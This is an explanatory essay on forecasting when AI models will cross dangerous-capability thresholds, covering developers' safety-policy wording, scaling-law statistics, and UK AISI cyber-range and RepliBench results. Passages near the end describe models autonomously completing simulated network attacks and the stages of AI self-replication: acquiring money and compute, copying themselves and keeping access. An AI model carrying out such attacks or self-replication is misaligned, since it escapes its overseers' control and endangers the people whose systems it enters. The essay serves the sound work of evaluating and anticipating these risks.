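# Why dangerous-capability thresholds are harder to forecast than benchmark averages

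## What is being forecast: a score or the crossing of a threshold

Dangerous-capability forecasting is the attempt to predict when an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do something that could cause very large-scale harm. The abilities that most worry developers and governments include helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction, and automating the research that produces the next AI model. Safeguards against these abilities take time to build and test, so developers and governments need warning before the model arrives.

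Average scores over many test questions tend to rise fairly regularly from one generation of models to the next, which has made general progress easier to anticipate. Forecasters have had much more trouble predicting when a model would first acquire a particular dangerous ability. That requires predicting when a model will meet a condition described in a safety policy, rather than what it will score on a test.

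### Items, averages, evaluations and thresholds

An item is a single test question or task with its own score. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to compare models, and the benchmark average is a model's mean score over those items. A model that solves 300 of 400 items has an average of 75 percent. Researchers can also average over several benchmarks, or use them to estimate a single capability index for each model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averages and indices describe a model's overall performance without showing which items it solved.

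A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower because it tests one hazardous ability. The tests may be exam questions about laboratory methods, a simulated computer network to attack, or trials comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company's evaluations should track progress and indicate when a model "may have" reached a threshold. The hedge matters because an evaluation gives evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold but doesn't settle the question. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing budget, and weak elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is.

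*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of developers' published policies, defines capability thresholds as descriptions of ability levels that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

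A model crosses a threshold when it first has the ability that the threshold describes. A declared crossing is a developer's statement that this has happened or that the developer cannot rule it out. The declaration can come after the actual crossing, because the developer may miss an ability the model already has, or before it, because the developer may declare a crossing as a precaution.

### The wording now in force

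OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a model that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that only the model's uplift counts, which is what novices achieve with the model beyond what they would achieve with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line but includes deploying the weapon as well as creating or obtaining it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its equivalent threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. Because these definitions differ, a model could cross one threshold without crossing another.

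A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber offense if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

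Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also be crossed in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and has plausible grounds to attribute much of the doubling to automation. Anthropic compares the new rate both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work. Doubling the rate is a stronger condition than doubling a year's gain because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

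OpenAI and Google define their thresholds differently. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to achieve a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google's acceleration level covers a model whose use has already made AI development substantially faster than the historical rate, which can be established only after the fact.

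Anthropic's text took effect on July 8, 2026. Google's dates from April 2026 and is the newest version on Google DeepMind's list. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the Critical cyber threshold in the same terms in August 2026. Later that month, however, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a revision was under way.

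None of these descriptions includes a test or a score. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Other developers have the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions, but Google's still contains the phrase "severe scale".

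### Three questions that often run together

The first question about any dangerous ability is what a present model can do, which is hard to measure. In August 2026 OpenAI had tested Astra and could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

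In a second kind of forecast, the forecaster fixes a date and predicts the score a future model will get on a benchmark. This is easy to check, because testers can run the benchmark once the model is available and compare its score with the prediction.

A benchmark forecaster picks a date and predicts the score, while someone forecasting when a future model will first cross a described threshold starts with the ability and predicts the date. Predicting the first crossing is harder still because it takes only one model from one developer. The forecaster therefore has to predict what the strongest model can do with the best elicitation anyone has managed, whereas an average over models would describe the typical one.

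People often confuse matters by using the answer to one question as the answer to another. A steady benchmark trend is good evidence about next year's score, but people often present it as evidence about when a threshold will be crossed. A failed evaluation is evidence about today's model, but it provides little evidence about how far away the crossing is. The wording of a threshold can add to the confusion. Anthropic counts a doubling of progress that it only expects, so a declared crossing can itself be a forecast, as it was in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing that declared the threshold met based on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had judged that the crossing had probably already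 happened.

### Why a crossing needs both a trend and a line

On a graph of a benchmark average over time, the points for released models lie near a rising line. A forecaster predicts a score by picking a date and reading the line's height there. To predict a crossing, the forecaster has to draw a horizontal line at the score where the dangerous ability begins and find the date when the two lines meet.

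Suppose the benchmark average is 50 today and rises by 10 points a year. Next year's score should be about 60, give or take about 3 points if past scores have strayed from the trend by that much. If the dangerous ability begins at a score of 70, the crossing is two years away. In general, the wait is (*h* − *s*) / *b*, where *h* is the threshold, *s* is the present score and *b* is the yearly gain. But if experts can say only that the ability begins somewhere between 60 and 90, the crossing could be anywhere from one to four years away, even if the trend is exact. That three-year range is much wider than the four months or so by which a 3-point error in the score would move the date. Faster progress would narrow the range, to one year at 30 points a year, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

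Forecasters can use past models' scores to estimate how fast scores will rise, but they cannot use them to determine which score marks the dangerous threshold until a model has crossed it. By then the forecast has lost most of its use. Before that, somebody has to judge what a model with a score of 70, for example, could do in the hands of a novice or an attacker. The threshold may also be a range of scores rather than a single one, because two models with the same average can differ in the one skill that an attack needs, so that one is dangerous and the other is not.

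Google tries to deal with this by setting an alert threshold below each critical level, which should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. On the graph, the alert line has to be below the critical line by at least the progress that models make between two assessments. If scores rise by 10 points a year and assessments come every six months, that is 5 points. Google adds that it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress reduces the buffer. This is a sensible way to manage uncertainty about how fast scores rise, but someone still has to estimate where the critical level lies before placing an alert below it.

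Anthropic's doubling condition fits this picture less neatly because it describes the rate of progress rather than a level of capability. One could in principle detect a doubling from a capability index, but no index shows how fast progress would have been without AI's help, or whether automation caused the change.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that crossings are harder to forecast than averages rests on five premises.

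1. A dangerous ability is composite. It exists only when several subskills, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and recovering from errors, work together in one attempt.
2. Testers score the decisive tasks pass or fail, so progress that stops short of full success leaves no trace in the score.
3. The evaluations have few items and testers run few trials of each, so luck can move the result a good deal.
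4. Danger can depend on the tail, the rare outcomes at the far end of a distribution. An attacker who can try a thousand times may need only one success.
5. Developers define the threshold by harm in the world, which depends on people, equipment and defences as well as on the model, so no score marks where it lies.

If all five hold, a forecaster could predict next year's benchmark average to within a point or two and still be wrong by years about when the threshold will be crossed. Composite abilities, pass/fail scoring and reliance on rare successes all affect the shape of the curve, which may stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply. Small tests make each point on the curve less certain. Because the threshold is defined by harm, the horizontal line that marks it has no fixed height.

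The developers' wording supports some of the premises better than others. It supports the first quite well, since Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, for example, covers a whole chain of work, from designing an agent to validating, formulating and disseminating it. It fits the fourth poorly in at least one case. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems, and one lucky success in a thousand tries would not obviously meet that. OpenAI is also more optimistic than the fifth premise. It tracks a category of risk only if it can find evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", so it is in effect claiming that a score can be a good enough proxy for the harm.

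Any of the premises could also be true but matter little. Subskills might improve in step, so that the composite ability follows the general average. Testers can give partial credit or, with funding, write more items. People and defences might change so slowly that the relation between score and harm stays stable for years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", but this is a possibility the company has not excluded rather than a finding.

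Some smooth quantity might therefore track the thresholds even if benchmark averages do not. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how capable models may become. They favour basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. If the limit were a fixed perplexity, forecasting when models will cross it would mean forecasting a score, but the danger might not begin at that score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes in the same report that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ in what they can do,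 and the danger threshold would again be a range of scores rather than a single value.

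## Why averages over many tasks can be extrapolated

Training a large language model costs too much for trial and error, so developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses or scores, and extend it to the size they have planned. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. Perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman favour for limits on capability, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

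The best-established scaling laws predict the loss *L* from *C*, the amount of computation that goes into training:

L = E + λ / C^η

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose λ and η to fit the small models' losses. If η is 0.15, for example, ten times the computation cuts the part of the loss above *E* by about 29 percent, however much computation was used to begin with.

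A forecast of loss still leaves open what the model will be able to do.

### From computation to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to close this gap with a two-step forecast. They trained 104 models on three public collections of text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers first fitted a curve from computation to loss, allowing for the amount of text each model saw per parameter. They then fitted a curve from loss to the error rate averaged over a set of tasks:

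Err = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and *k* and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the subtracted term grows and the error rate drops. Combining the two curves gives a predicted average error for any amount of computation.

The tasks included school science questions, reading comprehension and a few algorithmic puzzles. The researchers started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above guessing. They fitted the error curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training that model took about 20 times as much computation as training the other six together.

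The table gives the relative error of these predictions, which is the size of the miss divided by the true error rate. If a model gets 40 percent of items wrong, a relative error of 5 percent means the prediction was off by 2 percentage points.

| Training text | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
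| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

For the RedPajama model, the forecast of the average missed by only 0.05 percent, while the forecasts for the four single tasks missed by 5 to 26 percent. The 0.05 percent was probably partly luck, since the same method missed the RefinedWeb average by almost 3 percent and the average for a smaller RedPajama model, trained on much more text, by 3.6 percent. An error of a few percent is more representative, and it is still far smaller than the error of most single-task forecasts.

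### What averaging removes

The statistical reason is that misses on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose that the miss on a typical task has a standard deviation of *s* points, that the misses on any two tasks have a correlation of *r*, and that there are *n* tasks. The variance of the summed misses has *n* terms of *s*², one for each task, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average's miss:

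s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose *s* is 15 points and *n* is 17. This *s* is close to the typical size of the four RedPajama misses, although those are relative errors. If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance of the average is 225/17, or about 13.2. The average then typically misses by about 3.6 points, about a quarter of the typical miss on a single task. If *r* is 0.3, the variance is about 76.8 and the typical miss is about 8.8 points.

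Adding tasks helps only in the independent case. With 1,000 tasks, the typical miss falls to half a point when *r* is 0, but stays at 8.2 points when *r* is 0.3. Averaging removes only the part of the miss that is specific to each task. Anything that shifts all the scores in the same direction, such as a wrong forecast of the loss or a change in the training data, stays in the average.

The predicted averages in the experiment were off by much less than 8.8 points, which suggests that errors shared across tasks were small there. That makes sense, because Gadre and colleagues predicted each large model's performance from small models trained on the same text in much the same way. A forecaster looking several years ahead cannot count on that similarity, because new data or a new training method could shift scores on every task at once.

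The formula also shows that the average is a poor guide to any one task. With *r* at 0.3, even if a forecaster knew exactly how far the 17-task average would miss, the miss on an eighteenth task would still have a standard deviation of about 13 points. That is more than a year of progress at 10 points a year, the pace in the earlier example of a trend and a line. Someone forecasting a dangerous ability faces this problem, because the variation that averaging removes may determine when a model can first carry out an attack.

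An average can hide a sudden change on a single task. If a model's score on one task out of 46 jumped by 60 points, the average would rise by only 1.3 points. A rise that small could be mistaken for ordinary scatter around the trend, even if the task measured a dangerous capability.

### How the result has held up

The 2024 result depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit from loss to error, their forecast of the RedPajama average went from being off by 0.05 percent to being off by 10.64 percent. That model accounted for about nine-tenths of the computation behind the fit. Without it, they had to extrapolate across a more than 200-fold increase in computation instead of about 20-fold. The forecast of the loss never used the 1.4-billion-parameter model and was still within 0.7 percent, so the weak part was the step from loss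 to error. The remedy is to train a model closer to the target, but waiting for a larger model leaves less warning before a dangerous capability threshold is crossed.

The choice of tasks mattered less. The forecast for the average over all 46 tasks was still within 3 percent, and the researchers could drop as many as 40 tasks and keep the error below 10 percent. The error rose sharply when they dropped more. But they kept the tasks on which small models already did best, so the test does not show that any six tasks would be enough.

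Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the same 46 tasks one by one. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after the researchers transformed the loss. On the other 28, some scores fell as models improved, some rose and then fell, some stayed flat and then climbed steeply, and some were too noisy to extrapolate or had no trend. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a separate study, found similar variety. It reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, seem to fall and then recover with scale.

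The 39 percent figure applies to single tasks, so it does not contradict the forecast of the average. The average over all 46 tasks was predictable even though most of the individual tasks were not, as the variance formula leads us to expect when the irregularities are largely unrelated. The finding is stronger evidence against assuming that a particular ability will improve smoothly because the average does.

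Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend for a given task could depend on how researchers set up the experiment. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on RedPajama seemed to learn a conversational question-answering task sooner than models trained on C4, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. On a test of common sense, the scores of Gadre's models rose and fell, while those of another group's models followed a clean curve. Lourie and colleagues caution that they drew on only two existing projects, which may share biases, and that better methods could make such forecasts more reliable.

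Some later methods have in fact done better on single benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to computation. With *Q* as the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, their law is:

−log Q = A / C^α

The study ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the law on twelve benchmarks. The law's forecasts missed by about 2 points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, two-step forecasts, which predict the loss and then convert it into accuracy, missed by more than 4 points, while the direct law missed by 1.5. The paper attributes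 the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow during the conversion.

These results suggest that the 2024 table overstates the contrast. Part of the difficulty in predicting single tasks came from the method, and a single benchmark is also an average over many items, so some of the same cancelling happens within it. But a 6.7-fold increase in computing power is a short extrapolation. In Anthropic's example, where computing power triples every year, that increase would take about 21 months.

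The direct law also has conditions that a dangerous ability may not meet. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above an amount of computation that varied by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They also warn that composite tasks and tasks with a pass mark can improve in steps. A hazardous task that current models always fail would therefore be excluded from the fit, and it would also have failed the test Gadre and colleagues used to choose their 17 tasks.

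Other researchers have tried to handle irregular tasks by sorting them or by giving up fixed formulas. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) grouped tasks by how their difficulty changed with scale, extrapolated the groups that scaled predictably, and estimated the full score from those. Its average error was 1.55 percent on eight benchmarks for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past accuracy of many models. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Part of its advantage may come from using the losses on individual tokens, since averaging them into one number discards information about which parts of a text a model has learned to predict.

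The dispute has continued into 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls extending scaling laws from loss to task scores "substantially noisier and less reliable", but accepts that simple laws often work in controlled conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) relays one explanation, that marking answers only as right or wrong weakens the link between loss and accuracy.

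*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one required 256. Even then, the curves spread apart when extended far beyond the data. Curves from separate samples of 128 runs at each size agreed closely near the small models but gave very different values for *E*, the loss that no amount of computation removes.

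The same study relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design. It also notes that researchers often cannot predict what those abilities will be. A developer could therefore forecast next year's loss accurately but not know whether a model with that loss is dangerous until such a model exists. If the training data change, a given loss no longer implies the same abilities.

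### Equal steps in a score

Even a perfect forecast of an average is hard to interpret, because benchmark scores are not on an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, a step of one unit is the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. A model that scores 70 is probably more able than one that scores 60, but the gap in ability between them may not equal the gap between models that score 60 and 50. On a biology test, moving from 50 to 60 might require only more textbook facts, while moving from 60 to 70 might require the ability to plan an experiment.

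A smooth line therefore does not necessarily mean steady progress. Suppose that scores in four successive years are 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. Progress is steady in percentage points, but the odds of a right answer are 1, 1.5, 2.3 and 4, so progress seems to accelerate on that scale. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and we cannot tell from the test results which scale is closer to the ability that matters. A capability index has the same weakness, because the size of its units depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it.

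The objection barely affects a forecast of the score itself. If the trend holds, a model will reach 90 the following year, whatever a step of 10 points means. The objection matters when experts have to decide at what score a model becomes dangerous. They might judge that a dangerous model would have to be twice as far ahead of today's model as today's is ahead of last year's. If last year's model scored 50 and today's scores 60, they would count points and set the threshold at 80. But if the next few points require the planning skill that an attack needs, a model could be dangerous at 65.

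## Abilities that need many subskills at once

To break into a company's network, an attacker has to find a weak machine, take control of it, steal passwords, use them to reach other machines, and notice when something has gone wrong. An ability like this can stay out of reach for years while its subskills improve, because every step has to succeed.

### Multiplying the subskills

Suppose that a task needs *n* subskills, that each works with probability *p* in any one attempt, and that the success of one has no bearing on the success of the others. The chance that the first two both work is *p* × *p*, the chance that the first three work is *p*³, and the chance that the whole task succeeds is:

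P = p^n

A task that needs ten subskills, each of which works 70 percent of the time, succeeds in about 3 percent of attempts. If each subskill's success rate rises to 95 percent, the task succeeds in about 60 percent.

| Each subskill works | Task with 10 subskills | Task with 32 subskills |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 19.4% |
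| 99% | 90.4% | 72.5% |

A benchmark that tested the ten subskills separately would show a steady climb of 25 points. If the climb were 5 points a year, the success rate on the whole task would rise by 3 points in the first year and by 25 in the fifth. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first three scores on the whole task (2.8, 5.6 and 10.7 percent) would predict about 22 percent by the end of the fifth year, but the true figure would be 60 percent.

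The curve is smooth, and anyone who knew *p* and *n* could calculate *P* exactly. But small errors in either one can produce larger errors in *P*. For a task with 32 subskills, a forecaster who can place *p* only between 94 and 96 percent must allow for a success rate from 14 to 27 percent. An error in *n* can matter more. At 95 percent per subskill, the task succeeds 60 percent of the time if it needs 10 subskills and 19 percent if it needs 32.

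### The weakest link

Real subskills rarely have equal success rates. If ten subskills each succeed 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 35 percent of the time. If nine are at 98 percent and one is at 18, the average is still 90, but the task succeeds only 15 percent of the time. If nine are perfect and one is missing, the average is again 90, but the task never succeeds. For a given average, the product is largest when all the subskills are equal, so 35 percent is the highest possible success rate here, and a forecaster who knows only the average can't tell how far below that the actual rate is.

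An average also gives less warning when the subskills are unequal. Suppose nine subskills are at 95 percent and the tenth is at 5, so a task that needs all ten succeeds 3 percent of the time. If the tenth also reaches 95 percent, the task's success rate jumps to 60 percent, the same rise as before, but the average moves by only 9 points instead of 25. To anticipate the jump, a forecaster would have needed to track the tenth subskill separately.

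Uncertainty about dates compounds in the same way, because an ability that needs several subskills arrives only when the last of them does. If a forecaster gives each of ten subskills a 90 percent chance of being good enough by 2028, and treats them as independent, the chance that all ten will be good enough by then is only 35 percent.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. In the simplest version, expected output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, where each *q* is how well one worker does one task, so output rises steeply with skill. The name comes from the O-ring seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, the model also assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker.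 The equivalent for AI is that being very good at reading code does not make up for being unable to use a stolen password.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a later economic model that combines weak links with trade between sectors and can generate 50-fold differences in income between economies. The result illustrates how much multiplication can amplify modest differences in skill, but it is not evidence that AI abilities work this way. That would require tests in which AI models attempt both the individual subskills and the full task.

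### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps require different skills, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists as reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

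AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. A month later, a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

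If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30 percent completion rate would require a 96.3 percent success rate per step, because 0.963 to the power of 32 is about 0.3. A 60 percent completion rate would require 98.4 percent. An improvement of about 2 percentage points per step would therefore double the number of finished attacks. Each version had only ten runs, so the true completion rates could differ considerably from 30 and 60 percent, but the required change per step would still be small.

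Opus 4.6 offers a way to test the assumption of equal steps. The chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p*^*k*, so the expected number of completed steps is:

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

This sum comes to 16 when *p* is about 95.3 percent. At that rate, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 21.6 percent of its runs, or roughly two in ten. It finished none, but this could be luck, since a model with that completion rate would fail all ten runs about 9 percent of the time. Mythos Preview also finished less often than its average suggests. An average of 22 steps implies a success rate of 97.6 percent per step and a completion rate of about 46 percent, but AISI observed 30 percent.

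Both shortfalls would make sense if one or more of the later steps were harder than the rest. Mythos Preview got through about 18 steps on average in the seven runs it did not finish, compared with the 13 or so expected if every step were equally hard. But the evidence is limited, and there is another possible explanation. AISI capped the amount of text that a model could process in each run, which may have ended some runs while the model was still making progress.

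An average of 16 steps is an even poorer guide to completion if the steps are not equally hard. A model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the seventeenth would average 16 and never finish. A model that failed at the first step in half its runs and completed every step in the other half would also average 16, but would finish 50 percent of the time. Before April 2026, a forecaster who knew only Opus 4.6's average could not have told which kind of model it resembled. The ten failures suggested the first kind but did not show how soon a better model would get past the obstacle.

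### Fewer steps, harder attack

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet it went unsolved for longer. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. Neither could OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs.

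A forecast based on the number of steps would have been badly wrong for Cooling Tower. The first Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones fit a success rate of 96.3 percent per step, which predicts that a 7-step attack would succeed 77 percent of the time. The same calculation for the newer checkpoint predicts 89 percent, but AISI observed 30 percent. The newer checkpoint's results imply a failure rate of about 16 percent per step on Cooling Tower and 1.6 percent on The Last Ones.

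Part of the reason is that a step has no standard size. The Last Ones can be divided into either 32 steps or 9 milestones. With 9 milestones, the first Mythos Preview's 30 percent success rate on the whole task works out to 87.5 percent per milestone. The per-step and per-milestone rates both depend on how the task is divided as well as on the model. To forecast with the formula, forecasters must divide the task into parts whose difficulty is known from elsewhere, and for an attack that no model has completed, that division is a judgement.

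The first Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower also shows how failure at one step can hide a model's ability at later ones. The range was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before it. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. When a model fails early in a chain, the test provides no evidence about its ability at the later steps. The model might be unable to do them, or it might already be able to, in which case fixing the early problem would let it complete the attack with no further warning.

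### A range with no planned route

A third AISI range, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional research company. It has security features that the earlier ranges lacked, including automated protection on individual machines, and its designers planted no path for an attacker to follow. The model had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the company's research network.

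Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

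We would expect a jump from never completing the attack to always completing it if GPT-5.6 Sol lacked some subskill that its successors had. But a steep curve could look the same if we saw only two points on it. If the attack took 32 equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 91 to 99.8 percent would raise the completion rate from about 5 to about 95 percent. The reported results include no model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

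The test was also easier than its designers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the network's router settings that removed part of the chain by letting the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This makes little difference for a model that is reliable at every step. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, cutting ten steps to seven raises its completion rate from 60 to 70 percent. But if the models could not do one of the skipped steps, they would have failed the full chain. AISI plans to test a starting point outside the network in a later version. Until then, the failed prediction is good evidence that experts underestimated the models on most of the chain, and weaker evidence about the whole chain.

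### Testing the parts of self-replication

The ranges test whole attacks, but AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests self-replication in parts. To self-replicate, a model would have to copy itself to other computers without human help. The component tasks include getting money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to them.

Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five strongest models in the third quarter of 2025 did best on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep access.

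An average success rate of 60 percent across the stages of self-replication can overstate how close a model is to completing the whole process. If there are four stages and a model succeeds at each 60 percent of the time, it completes all four 13 percent of the time. If its success rates are 95 percent at each of the first two stages, 30 percent at the third and 20 percent at the fourth, the average is still 60 percent, but it completes all four only 5 percent of the time. If its success rate at the last stage is zero, it never completes the process, however good it is at other stages such as raising money.

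Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgment that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble with the later stages. The institute also warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. The tests use controlled, simplified environments, and passing each part separately doesn't prove that a model can complete them all in order, when errors from one stage affect the next.

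RepliBench still helps forecasters because it shows which stages hold models back, whereas every model might score zero on a test of the whole process. For early warning, the scores on copying and keeping access are more useful than the average, since further progress at raising money would lift the average without bringing self-replication much closer.

### Knowledge and laboratory work

Biology requires even more varied subskills, including knowing the science, planning experiments, finding data and processing it with software, writing laboratory instructions, working out why an experiment failed, and doing the physical work.

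Models have acquired the subskills of laboratory support at different times. In early 2024, they first outscored people with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions, where the human average was 38 percent. At the end of that year, they first wrote experiment instructions that AISI judged feasible. By 2025, the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping with failed experiments. But AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that a trained researcher gives.

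One of the institute's tests nearly isolates the difficulty of combining subskills. In a routine genetic engineering design task, models with access to software tools had learned to find the information they needed, but they still struggled to complete a design from start to finish and sometimes put the pieces together in the wrong order. Keeping track of a long task seems to be a separate subskill, which a test of the individual pieces would miss.

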